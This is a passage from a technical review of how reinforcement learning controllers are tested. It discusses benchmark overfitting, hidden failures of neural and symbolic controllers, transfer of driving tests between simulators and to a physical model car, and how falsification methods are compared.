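One possible remedy, which Vinitsky and colleagues proposed in 2020, is to train a controller against several adversaries at once, so that it has to withstand a range of disturbances and can't specialise in one. A varied group of adversaries may also make training less likely to stall at a point where neither side can improve by small steps, even though the controller is not the best response to its worst-case adversary.

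Adversarial training also doesn't reliably protect against ordinary noise. Zhao and colleagues trained some controllers with adversarial disturbances to their observations and tested them with random noise and changed physics. These controllers sometimes performed better than those trained with plain PPO, but often performed worse.

### Fields that compete on one benchmark

A field can overfit to a fixed benchmark even if no controller memorises anything. For example, 20 training methods might be equally good on average over all versions of a task, but differ by chance on any one version, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If these deviations are independent and normally distributed, the best method on that version will score, on average, about 9 points above its average over all versions. If the field uses that version as its benchmark, researchers will refine the winner and drop the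 other 19, which were just as good overall.

Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this problem, which Whiteson and colleagues had called evaluation overfitting in 2011. They argue that the name of a task, such as "control the traffic lights at a junction", covers a large family of environments with different lanes, turns and traffic. Researchers usually pick one or a few of them. A fairer score for a method would be

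E = Σᵢ sᵢpᵢ,

where sᵢ is its score in environment i and pᵢ is the weight of that environment, for example how common it is.

For traffic lights, they built such a family from 164 junctions in Salt Lake City and ran six control methods on all of them. Four used reinforcement learning. The other two were conventional methods, a fixed timetable tuned for each junction and a control rule called Max pressure. The score was the average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned timetable, so 1 means no improvement and lower is better. A learning method called IPPO scored 0.84 on the single Ingolstadt junction used for previously reported results. Across the whole family, it scored 1.7 and came last, and both conventional methods beat all four learning methods.

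Jayawardana and colleagues trained a new IPPO controller for every junction, and the method still did badly at most of them. Its poor score therefore can't be the result of a controller overfitting to junctions in Ingolstadt and then failing at those in Utah. More careful tuning for each junction might have helped, and the researchers say that their results are not evidence against using reinforcement learning for traffic lights.

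The choice of environment also mattered in much smaller tasks. In one, a simulated quadcopter has to fly through an obstacle course. PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, did equally well with one set of obstacle lengths, but with another PPO was ahead by about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. The researchers had checked that every version was solvable. The easiest version of a task generally gave the best scores, so a researcher who simplifies an environment for convenience will tend to overestimate how well a method works.

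People who design environments can overfit as well. The standard pendulum task rewards swinging the pendulum upright and penalises large forces. A penalty that suits a light pendulum may be too severe for a heavy one, in which case the learning algorithm fails mainly because of the penalty. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) describes how researchers might accidentally cause a similar problem. If an algorithm does badly on a task, they may shorten the runs or vary the starting states until it learns. Algorithms tested later are then compared with it in an environment that was adjusted to suit it.

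Selecting methods by their training scores can favour fragile ones. Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO on five tasks. For each task and type of disturbance, they calculated the correlation between the variants' training scores and their overall test scores as the disturbance grew. Of the 20 correlations, 18 were negative, meaning that variants with higher training scores tended to do worse under disturbance. The strongest correlation was −0.946, for HalfCheetah with noisy observations.

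The general pattern is more convincing than the individual figures. With only seven variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 20 correlations do. The 20 correlations are also not independent, because they all use the same variants.

### Is simplicity to blame?

LIBERO is much more complex than cart-pole, with three-dimensional physics, camera images, many objects and written instructions. Models could still memorise it because the tests hardly differed from the training tasks, so a fixed environment can cause overfitting even when it is complex.

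Zhang and colleagues blame overfitting on simplicity, which they measure by the length of the program that defines an environment. They note that the code for some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes and the core of MuJoCo about one megabyte, both tiny compared with the real world. But their own experiments don't fit this explanation very well. MuJoCo is the larger program, yet its tasks were the ones that algorithms could learn without seeing anything. When the researchers put driving videos behind 16 Atari games, performance fell sharply in many of them, which suggests that controllers needed to watch the screen in those games. The important factor seems to be whether different situations call for different actions.

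A small environment can offer many different situations. An empty grid of 12 by 9 cells has 108 × 107 = 11,556 ways to place a coffee machine and an office in different cells. A controller that sees a new arrangement in every run can't succeed by memorising one route. A photorealistic kitchen in which nothing ever moves looks more complex, but it has only one arrangement to learn.

Zhao and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which controllers generalised better after training on more random variations. One used mazes, and another, by Cobbe and colleagues, used program-generated arcade levels, the approach behind their benchmarks CoinRun and Procgen. In the comparison by Zouitine and colleagues, domain randomisation, which uses no adversary, had the best average score on all five tasks.

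Variety in training doesn't always help. In Walker2d, Zhao and colleagues trained some controllers with a new combination of mass, friction, wind and gravity in every run. In tests with the same amount of variation, these controllers scored 2,985.2 on average, against 3,228.7 for controllers trained with fixed physics. The difference is small compared with the spread between controllers, but there is no sign of a benefit. More varied training is also harder and can fail altogether. In the worst case, domain randomisation was only about half as good as M2TD3.

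These experiments provide good evidence that fixed environments cause overfitting, but much weaker evidence that simple ones do. To isolate the effect of simplicity, researchers would have to compare simple and complex environments, each with few and with many variations, and none of these experiments does that. Simple environments are often also fixed, since they have fewer features for a tester to vary. Cart-pole, for example, has no camera, so varying it could not have revealed π0's trouble with new viewpoints.

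Patterson and colleagues argue that research fields are most at risk of overfitting to environments of middling difficulty. At first, no method can solve a hard problem, so any success is informative. Once several methods do passably well, reviewers begin to expect every new method to beat them, and researchers tune their work for ever smaller gains. Reviewers dismiss results from simpler environments as too easy. The argument is based on experience rather than an experiment, but it is plausible that people overfit most where they compete hardest. The competition can apparently continue long after a benchmark has become easy, since developers still report scores near 100% on LIBERO that differ by fractions of a point.

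Easy environments can still be useful if testers vary them. All four learning methods that Jayawardana and colleagues tried got a perfect score on the standard cart-pole, so the task could not distinguish between them. When the researchers created 576 versions of the task and trained each method on every one, some methods did clearly worse than others.

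## What a result in one environment shows about others

A single failed run proves that a controller can fail in that environment. A pass proves much less, even about the same environment, because a controller that never fails must succeed from every starting state and under every disturbance, and a search tries only some of them.

How much a result in one environment shows about another depends on how the two are related. Sometimes the simple environment is a special case of the complex one. For example, a cart-pole simulator with adjustable wind includes the ordinary windless cart-pole, because the tester can set the wind to zero. A controller that drops the pole in the windless environment will therefore also drop it in the larger simulator at that setting. If the controller passes without wind, its performance at every other wind speed is still untested.

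In most pairs of environments, neither contains the other. Two companies' driving simulators, for example, may model tyres, cameras and pedestrians differently. A failure in one may come from a quirk of that simulator, so only an experiment can show whether it reappears in the other.

A failure in any environment counts against a general claim. For example, the claim that controllers with a high average score have no serious failures is false if even one such controller fails seriously, whether it controls a pendulum or a lorry.

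### High averages and hidden failures

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, found such counterexamples in two very simple benchmarks. One is the standard pendulum task. If θ is the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity and a the torque that the controller applies, each step earns

r = −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001a².

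The best possible score is therefore 0, and a run lasts 200 steps. In the other, cart-pole swing-up, the controller must swing the pole upright before balancing it. The reward at each step is cos θ, so the maximum score for a 500-step run is 500.

The researchers compared controllers of very different sizes. They trained deep networks with TD3, then fitted small networks of 10 or 25 neurons to the deep networks' behaviour. They also fitted short formulas, called symbolic controllers, and tuned them to raise the average score. Engineers like such formulas because people can read and check them. One more formula for the pendulum came from Landajuela and colleagues, who had published it in 2021:

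a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27.

In the simulator used for training, this formula averaged −150 over 100 runs and the deep network averaged −149, so on average they performed about equally well.

Cyranka and colleagues then changed the simulator's numerical integration scheme, which advances the motion in time steps of h seconds. The explicit Euler scheme computes the new angle from the old velocity, while the semi-implicit scheme updates the velocity first and computes the angle from that. Suppose the angle is 0.1 radians, the velocity is 1 radian per second, the acceleration is −4 radians per second squared and h is 0.05. The explicit scheme gives a new angle of 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15. The semi-implicit scheme first lowers the velocity to 0.8 and then gets 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14. Both schemes approximate the same physics and approach the exact motion as h shrinks.

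| Pendulum controller | Semi-implicit (as in training) | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |
| Formula of Landajuela and colleagues | −150 | −703 |

*Average score over 100 runs with a time step of 0.05 seconds, from Cyranka and colleagues.*

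Switching from the semi-implicit to the explicit scheme barely changed the deep network's score, but lowered the published formula's by 553 points. The pattern was similar when the time step was halved to 0.025 seconds. The published formula averaged −318 with the semi-implicit scheme and −994 with the explicit one, while the deep network averaged −298 and −278. These scores are comparable only within one step size, because halving the step doubles the number of steps in the same simulated time and so roughly doubles the score. In cart-pole swing-up, where training used the explicit scheme, switching to the semi-implicit one lowered the deep network's score by 2 points, the small network's by 60 and the formula's by 114.

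A controller can have a good average and still fail badly in a few runs, so the researchers also searched for the worst starting states. They looked for persistent solutions, their term for trajectories that stay more than a set distance ε from the desired state for the whole run. The search method, CMA-ES, draws a random batch of starting states, keeps those with the highest total penalty and draws the next batch near them. For the pendulum, the penalty was the reward with its sign flipped. For the cart-pole, they added half the square of each of the two velocities to the penalty and switched off the rule that ends a run when the cart goes too far. Without these changes, the search could have missed controllers that balance the pole while the cart speeds away.

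Over 1,000 steps in the pendulum's training simulator, the worst run the researchers found for the deep network scored −426. The worst scores were −874 for the published formula, −927 for the small network, and −9,869.6 for one of the researchers' own formulas. The last score equals −1,000 × π², the total for a pendulum that hangs motionless straight down throughout the run. There, sin θ and ω are both zero and the tuned formulas output no torque, so the controller presumably left the pendulum hanging. An average over 100 random starts would almost never include this case. Before calling the failure serious, a tester would want to know whether a slight nudge is enough to get the pendulum out of this position.

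The cart-pole searches show that a controller can pass in one simulator but fail when the time step or integration scheme changes. At the training time step of 0.01 seconds, the worst run found for the deep network had a positive score under both integration schemes. With half that time step and the semi-implicit scheme, the worst run scored about −396,000. The small network's worst run scored −521 in the training simulator and about −2.7 million under the other scheme.

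Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Their averages fit this, but they had only one deep network for each task, and the smaller controllers were imitations of it, so some of the fragility may come from imperfect copying rather than size. The worst cart-pole run also came from the small network, even though the formula was simpler.

### Proving that a failure exists

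A bad trajectory in a simulation could be an artefact of rounding, especially after thousands of steps. To rule this out, Cyranka and colleagues wrote programs that prove mathematically that a trajectory exists. Their strongest results concern periodic orbits, in which the system returns to exactly the same state after a fixed number of steps and so repeats its failure forever. With the published formula, the explicit scheme and a time step of 0.05 seconds, the pendulum can spin through a full turn every 28 steps, or 1.4 simulated seconds, losing at least 0.64 points at every step.

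Let g be the function that advances the system, including its controller, by one step. The states x₁, …, xₘ form a periodic orbit if x₂ = g(x₁), x₃ = g(x₂) and so on, and g(xₘ) equals x₁ up to full turns of the pendulum. Moving all terms to one side combines these conditions into a single equation, G(X) = 0, where X is the list of all m states. The proof has four steps.

1. The evolutionary search supplies a bad trajectory, and Newton's method refines part of it into a list X̄ for which G(X̄) is almost zero.
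2. The program defines T(X) = X − A·G(X), where A is a matrix close to the inverse of G's derivative. If A is invertible, T leaves X unchanged exactly when G(X) = 0.
3. The program looks for a number Z below 1 such that T shrinks the distance between any two points near X̄ by at least the factor Z. It also computes Y, an upper limit on how far T moves X̄ itself.
4. If Y/(1 − Z) is no larger than the radius of the region where step 3 holds, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one true orbit there, at most Y/(1 − Z) from X̄.

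If, say, Y is 10⁻⁸ and Z is 0.5, the true orbit lies within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the computed one. Rounding errors cannot invalidate the result because the program uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain it. One third, for example, might become the range from 0.333 to 0.334.

For the formula tuned by gradient, the researchers proved that periodic orbits exist even in the training simulator, where its average score was −207. For the published formula, all 100 plotted runs in the training simulator ended upright, but the researchers proved that with a time step of 0.001 seconds it has a periodic orbit under both schemes. The orbit takes 1,870 steps (1.87 seconds) under one scheme and 1,839 steps (1.84 seconds) under the other. Both schemes approach the exact motion as the step shrinks, so this close agreement suggests that the orbit is part of the pendulum's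 physics and did not show up in the training simulator because its time step was too coarse. However, the controller acts at every step, so at 0.001 seconds it was also acting 50 times as often as in training.

These theorems prove that orbits exist in the simulator's equations, which leave out the friction and delays of a physical pendulum. Not every proven orbit is a serious failure, either. Those that Cyranka and colleagues proved to exist for the deep network in cart-pole swing-up are small oscillations close to upright.

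Such proofs are practical only in small environments. A pendulum has two state variables, so the 1,870-step orbit has about 3,740 unknowns, and the matrix A has about 14 million entries. For a robot with 30 state variables, an orbit of the same length would have 56,100 unknowns and A would have over three billion entries. The program also needs equations that it can differentiate automatically.

Interval arithmetic is also difficult because the ranges widen with every step. For one pendulum trajectory of 1,000 steps, the program had to store numbers with 163 bits of precision, compared with the usual 53. Wide networks make the ranges grow faster. The researchers could simulate the deep network's worst cart-pole runs but could not prove how bad they were. This is a good reason to choose a simple environment when the goal is to be certain that a failure exists.

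### Two versions of the same robot

Researchers often assume that a ranking of methods will hold in similar environments. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested this assumption with Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. OpenAI Gym (the forerunner of Gymnasium) and the DeepMind Control suite both offer a version of Hopper that runs on MuJoCo.

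The Gym and DeepMind versions differ in three main ways. DeepMind's robot has an extra link in its torso, with one more joint to control. Gym's reward combines a bonus for staying upright, a bonus for forward speed and a small penalty for large torques, while DeepMind's reward always lies between 0 and 1. Gym ends the run when the robot falls, while DeepMind's version continues to 1,000 steps, so a fallen robot can stay on the ground and receive no reward.

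The study compared three training algorithms, each with 30 random seeds. SAC learns directly from experience, whereas MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the environment. On Gym's Hopper, MBPO and ALM did at least as well as SAC. On DeepMind's version, SAC performed poorly but earned some reward, while MBPO and ALM earned none. With 30 seeds, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Voelcker and colleagues removed the rule for ending runs from Gym's version because it seemed a likely cause of the reversal. MBPO then did badly, but SAC and ALM scored about as before, so the rule explains at most part of the reversal. The algorithms' settings may have contributed, because all three algorithms first appeared in papers that used Gym's Hopper and the study kept the same settings for both versions. But moderate retuning did not fix the poor results of MBPO or ALM. TD-MPC2, a newer algorithm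 that also learns a model, does well on DeepMind's Hopper.

The rule for ending runs had a clearer effect on DIAYN, an algorithm that learns without a reward by trying to produce behaviours that a second network can tell apart. Its inventors had reported a variety of dynamic movements in Gym's Hopper. When Voelcker and colleagues ran it on DeepMind's version, the robot dropped into different static poses, because there was no penalty for falling over and the second network could tell apart different ways of lying on the floor.

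This experiment compares training algorithms, not attacks. Every algorithm was trained afresh in each environment, so the experiment doesn't test whether a controller trained in one version would work in the other. It does give reason to doubt that robustness rankings carry over between environments, because how badly an attack hurts a controller depends on what the controller has learned, and that changed drastically between two versions of one robot. But two algorithms could swap places in ordinary score and still lose the same share of it under attack. SAC and MBPO couldn't be compared this way on DeepMind's Hopper, because MBPO's controllers had no reward for an attack to reduce. Nodari's grid worlds give more direct evidence that attack rankings can reverse, since his two main blinding attacks swapped places between Cookie World and Symbol World.

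### The same driving tests in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) ran identical driving tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a pedestrian detector that warns the driver but does not brake.

The researchers kept the scene as simple as possible, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. Five numbers define a test: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. An evolutionary search looked for dangerous combinations, and a test counted as a failure if PeVi had not detected the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them. Forty searches in each simulator produced 400 tests from PreScan, with 229 failures, and 400 from Pro-SiVIC, with 236, so the two simulators look interchangeable on these totals.

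They then ran each set of tests in the other simulator. Of the 236 tests that failed in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) also failed in PreScan. Of the 229 that failed in PreScan, only 78 (34%) also failed in Pro-SiVIC. Passes in PreScan were also unreliable, since 38 of the 171 (22%) failed in Pro-SiVIC. A test that had failed in PreScan was only somewhat more likely to fail in Pro-SiVIC than one that had passed.

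Most of the disagreement came from how the simulators moved the car and the pedestrian rather than from PeVi. In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC but not in PreScan. The simulators also used different-looking pedestrians. PreScan's was a man who swung his arms as he ran, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who moved her arms like a sprinter.

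The search may have reduced the agreement, because it favors situations that look most dangerous in one simulator, including some that are dangerous only because of that simulator's quirks. Randomly chosen tests might transfer at a different rate. The passes were also unusual, since each was a collision or near miss in which PeVi did detect the pedestrian.

A broad pattern carried over between the two simulators better than individual failures did. In both, every test the searches produced with the car at 72 km/h or more was a failure. Otherwise, the conditions associated with failure differed. Car speed mattered most in PreScan, while the pedestrian's direction and speed mattered most in Pro-SiVIC.

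Before attributing a difference in results to the simulators, a tester needs to know how often each simulator gives the same outcome when a test is repeated. Some simulators give varying outcomes, which engineers call flakiness. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, treats flakiness as separate from the gap between simulation and reality but notes that it makes that gap harder to measure. In the study by Borg and colleagues, about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC never reached PeVi, so the researchers ran every Pro-SiVIC test 20 times and used the most frequent outcome.

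### From a simulated car to a physical one

Two simulators can agree with each other without either matching reality. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale model car on an 11-metre track with a simulation of both. They trained two versions of each of three neural network designs that steer by camera, one for the simulator and one for the real car. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

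The researchers then disturbed the camera images in 321 ways in each world, for a total of 642 runs. Most of the disturbances were ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. The other 36 were adversarial. For these, the researchers overlaid every image with a pattern they had calculated to push the steering to one side.

Corrupted images caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the real car than in simulation, while adversarial images caused fewer and less severe ones. One network, Chauffeur, failed under 8 of the 12 adversarial disturbances in simulation and under none on the real car, while another, DAVE-2, failed under all 12 in both. The researchers suggest that the finely calculated adversarial patterns are weaker on the real car because real images are noisier and less predictable than simulated ones. They attribute the extra failures under corruption to details the simulator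 lacks, such as changing light, friction and mechanical delays.

| Tests moved from → to | Failures that reappeared | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan → Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 38 of 171 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC → PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 0 of 164 (0%) |
| Simulated → physical model car, corrupted images | about 90% | 25 of 86 (29%) |
| Simulated → physical model car, adversarial images | 22 of 32 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

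*Calculated from the results of Borg and colleagues and Stocco and colleagues. The figure of about 90% is an estimate, because the published counts differ by a few runs.*

The asymmetry between failures and passes within one environment does not hold across environments. When tests moved from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC, 78% of the passes held but only 34% of the failures did, so a tester can't assume that failures will reappear or that passes won't hold. The most useful comparison is between how often tests that failed in the first environment fail in the second and how often tests that passed do. If the failed tests are far more likely to fail again, results in the first environment are good predictors of results in the second. By this measure, Pro-SiVIC results predicted PreScan results very well, but prediction in the other direction was poor.

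In the model-car experiment, each environment had its own networks, so some of the difference in the figures may come from the networks rather than the environments. The experiment shows whether the same testing procedure gives the same result in both environments, but not whether a single controller fails in both.

Whether a simulator appears faithful also depends on which measurement the tester uses. Stocco and colleagues found no significant difference between the steering angles in simulation and on the real car, but the cars took different paths, and the real car made sharper and more frequent corrections.

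Testers can use several simulators together to predict failures in another environment. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) ran lane-keeping networks on 10,260 generated roads in two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity. They grouped the roads by features such as the number and sharpness of the curves, and tried to predict how often each group would cause failures in a simulated copy of a model car. Failure rates in a single simulator correlated with those in the copy at between 0.34 and 0.73, depending on the network and the simulator.

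Biagiola and colleagues then multiplied the two simulators' failure rates. If a group of roads always fails in one and never in the other, the product is 1 × 0 = 0, so the method predicts a failure only where both simulators show one. In four of six cases, the product correlated better with the copy than either simulator did alone. Multiplying removes false alarms, which suits a team that can run only a few tests on a track. It also discards every real failure that only one simulator reproduces, so a team whose priority is to miss nothing should investigate the disagreements too. The copy was itself a simulator, and the paper justifies using it by citing matching steering angles, although that measure had not revealed the difference in the cars' paths.

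Later work tries to identify the part of a simulator responsible when a failure does not transfer. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares pure simulation, real driving and two mixtures of them, using a small car with a camera and a laser scanner. It separates differences in actuation (how the car responds to commands) from differences in perception and in driving behaviour, and links these causes to the failures that did not transfer.

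Engineers in the industry also judge simulators part by part. Those interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, described fidelity as dependent on the purpose of the test. A simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing its cameras, because light, shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce.

Some benchmark designers avoid the question of transfer by making a narrower claim. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar driving situation with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so that any drop in performance comes from the one thing that changed. The paper does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

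## Environments too easy or too hard for comparing test methods

To compare two test methods, a tester runs both in the same environment and counts the failures each one finds, or measures how soon each finds its first. The environment has to allow a better method to get a better result. If the controller fails in nearly every run, any method will find a failure at once. If it almost never fails, every method will probably find nothing. A tie in either case is no evidence that the methods are equally good.

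### The chance of finding a failure at random

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that a randomly drawn test makes the controller fail. A single test misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that random testing finds at least one failure in n runs is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Solving for p gives the failure rate at which random testing succeeds with a chosen probability:

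p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A random search of 75 runs has a 50% chance of finding at least one failure if about 0.9% of tests fail. This failure rate is p = 1 − 0.5^(1/75) ≈ 0.0092.

| Failure rate p | 75 runs | 300 runs | 1,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 1% | 53 | 95 | over 99.9 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 26 | 78 |
| 0.01% | 0.7 | 3 | 14 |

*Chance, in percent, that random testing finds at least one failure.*

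An environment's difficulty depends on the test budget as well as the failure rate, p. When p is 0.1%, random testing usually finds no failures in 75 runs but usually finds at least one in 1,500.

The formula also gives a rough idea of where two methods can differ most. Suppose that, in every environment, the tests proposed by a guided method fail five times as often as random ones. (This is a simplification, since a real guided search tends to improve as it goes.) With 300 runs and p = 0.13%, random testing succeeds 32% of the time and the guided method 86%, a gap that 30 repetitions would easily reveal. With p = 2%, both succeed almost every time. With p = 0.003%, they succeed 1% and 4% of the time, and 30 repetitions of each would probably produce no more than one or two successes.

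### Nine industrial systems

The cruise-control results of Song and colleagues come from a larger comparison of nine industrial systems, including automatic parking, a chemical reactor and the fuel supply of a car engine. They tested each system with its traditional controller and one or more learned ones, using the same four search methods throughout. They ran 30 searches per method, with 300 simulations per search.

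| Controller | Global Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, learned (DDPG) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Parking, learned (TD3) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reactor, learned (all three) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, learned (A2C) | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |

*Searches out of 30 that found a violation of the safety requirement, from Song and colleagues. *

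Both learned parking controllers failed in the first simulation of every search. A tester could have found these failures with a single random input, so the perfect scores don't show that any of the methods searches well. Song and colleagues had planned to search only systems that passed 100 random simulations. They seem to have applied this rule to whole systems rather than to each controller, because the traditional parking controller passed, and no search made it fail.

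None of the four methods found a failure in any of the learned reactor controllers, in 360 searches and 108,000 simulations. This result doesn't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods are not effective enough for learned controllers, because even a perfect method would find nothing in a controller that has no failures. The same methods found failures in the traditional reactor controller in nearly every search, so they could find failures in that environment.

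The fuel-control results do separate the methods. Global Nelder–Mead found a failure in the PPO controller in every search, after about seven simulations on average, while simulated annealing and SOAR never found one. With the traditional controller, the ranking reversed. These differences may come from the software tools rather than the search methods. Global Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES ran in Breach, the other two ran in S-TaLiRo, and each tool adds its own techniques. For example, if the PPO controller's failures lay at the extremes of the input range, a tool that tested the extremes early would find them quickly whatever method it used afterwards. Song and colleagues do not investigate this possibility.

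Most of the controllers were too easy or too hard to break for the methods to differ much. The study covers 24 controllers for six systems: parking, lane keeping, cruise control, fuel control, the reactor and a steam condenser. Nine passed every search, and eight failed in at least 24 of 30 searches under every method. The other seven had clearly mixed results or failed at least occasionally.

When every method succeeds, a tester can still compare how many simulations each one needed. All four methods made the A2C lane-keeping controller fail in at least 29 of 30 searches, but simulated annealing took 64 simulations on average and the others took between 5 and 8. This measure can't distinguish the methods on the parking controllers, because every method needed exactly one simulation.

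The average number of simulations can mislead because it usually leaves out the searches that failed. CMA-ES broke the A2C fuel controller in only four of 30 searches, and those four took an average of 61 simulations. If we count the other 26 at their full 300 simulations, the average is 268.

### Guided and random testing in seven environments

Mazouni and Gotlieb compared the full method, a simpler variant and random testing in their replication of MDPFuzz.

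1. Draw starting states at random, run the controller from each, and store them in a pool. For each state, record its sensitivity, which is how much the total reward changes when the state changes slightly.
2. Pick a state from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, alter it slightly and run the controller again.
3. If the run fails, record the failure. Otherwise, add the altered state to the pool if its reward was lower than the original's or if the run was unfamiliar.
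4. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

To judge familiarity, MDPFuzz calculates a density for the sequence of states s₀, s₁, … in the run:

d = f(s₀) × f(s₀, s₁)/f(s₀) × f(s₁, s₂)/f(s₁) × …

Here f estimates how common a state, or a pair of successive states, has been so far. The estimates come from two Gaussian mixture models, which describe past data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. A low d means the run is unfamiliar. The simpler variant leaves out this calculation and keeps only the states that lowered the reward.

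Each method ran 5,000 tests in each of seven environments. Three were common teaching examples: cart-pole, a taxi on a grid and Lunar Lander. The other four, from the original study, were a two-legged walker, an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, a cooperative navigation task and the driving simulator CARLA. Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated everything five times, or three times in CARLA.

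Both guided methods found more failures than random testing in every environment except Lunar Lander. The simpler variant found 175% more failures than the full method in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA, but the two did not differ significantly in the other five environments. Most of these environments therefore showed that guidance helps, but only ACAS Xu and CARLA distinguished the two guided methods.

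In Lunar Lander, all three methods performed equally well. The controller there fails in about 0.5% of cases, the lowest rate of the seven, but 5,000 random tests should still find about 25 failures, so a shortage of failures does not seem to explain the tie. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that the failures were spread evenly over the possible tests, which would leave a guided search with nothing to follow. When they ran the controller on four million evenly spaced tests, however, they found that the failures were unevenly spread, with a dense region in one corner. A better method could have concentrated on that corner and beaten random testing, so they treat the tie as a sign of a weakness in the guided methods.

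When methods tie with random testing, the cause can therefore be the methods or the environment, and a tester cannot determine which from p alone. Mazouni and Gotlieb could map the failures only because a Lunar Lander test consists of two numbers, the horizontal and vertical parts of the initial force. The work needed to make such a map grows steeply with each added number, and a test in CARLA has 406.

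Mazouni and Gotlieb counted failures instead of only checking whether a search found any. This kept their comparison informative, since with 5,000 tests and p = 0.5%, random testing is virtually certain to find at least one. However, a method can raise its count by finding near-copies of one failure, so Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, also measure diversity. They group nearly identical tests and divide the number of groups by the number of tests, so 100 failing tests in 20 groups would score 0.2. Their method, WOGAN, trains a neural network to generate many different failing tests.

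### How a slow simulator hides a method's own cost

Guidance takes computing time because MDPFuzz has to calculate 801 densities for a run of 400 states. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that this more than doubled the total running time in six of the seven environments, compared with the simpler variant. The difference was small in CARLA because running the simulator took longer than calculating the densities.

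Let s be the time that one simulation takes and h the time that the method spends choosing and evaluating each test. Compared with a method that costs nothing, the running time grows by a factor of

(s + h)/s = 1 + h/s.

As a hypothetical example, if the guided method adds half a second to each test (h = 0.5) and the simulation takes 0.2 seconds, the guided method takes 3.5 times as long as an unguided one to run the same number of tests. If the simulation takes 30 seconds, the guided method takes less than 2% longer. Thirty seconds is realistic because a test in BeamNG, the driving simulator that Peltomäki and Porres used, typically takes 30 to 40 seconds.

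When the budget is a fixed amount of time, guidance finds more failures only if it multiplies the number of failures per test by more than the same factor, 1 + h/s. In a fast environment, MDPFuzz would have to find over twice as many failures per test as the simpler variant to match its total. If tests are limited by number instead, the extra time guidance takes does not affect the comparison, however fast the simulator is.

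Mazouni and Gotlieb saw both effects when they reran the original MDPFuzz code on time budgets. In CARLA, the simpler variant needed 16 hours to run as many tests as the full method ran in 24, so the break-even factor was 1.5. With that code, the full method found enough extra failures in CARLA to make up for its longer running time, and someone who had tested only there would have recommended it. In the other environments, the simpler variant did better once Mazouni and Gotlieb had fixed the bugs. In the rewritten version, the full method lost its advantage in CARLA too.

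Whether two methods look close can also depend on whether the budget is set in simulations or in time. On the traditional fuel controller, Song and colleagues report that successful searches by SOAR took 157 simulations and 411 seconds on average, while those by simulated annealing took 148 simulations and 295 seconds. The difference is 6% in simulations and 39% in time. A drawback of time budgets is that the results depend on the computer.

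### The ARCH-COMP benchmarks

The best-known benchmarks for falsification come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test or verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover eight tools. The environments include a car with an automatic gearbox, an engine's fuel control, five cars following one another, an F-16 fighter that must avoid the ground, and a pacemaker. Only some of the controllers are learned, including a neural network that positions a levitating magnet and another that regulates a steam condenser.

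Each environment comes with one or more requirements, such as "the car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds". The organisers asked for ten searches per requirement, each using up to 1,500 simulations. Participants ran the searches on their own machines and submitted the failing inputs, and the organisers reran many of them to confirm the failures. The organisers also published results for uniform random search. They declared no winner, partly because some tools could not handle every requirement.

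The competition has two sets of rules for inputs. In one, participants choose the shape of the input signals. In the other, the format is fixed. For example, the throttle and brake may change only every five seconds. The fixed format covers 29 requirements.

| Result of random search | Number of requirements |
|---|---|
| Found a failure in all ten searches | 15 |
| Found a failure in some searches | 6 |
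| Found none, but at least one tool did | 6 |
| Found none, and neither did any tool | 2 |

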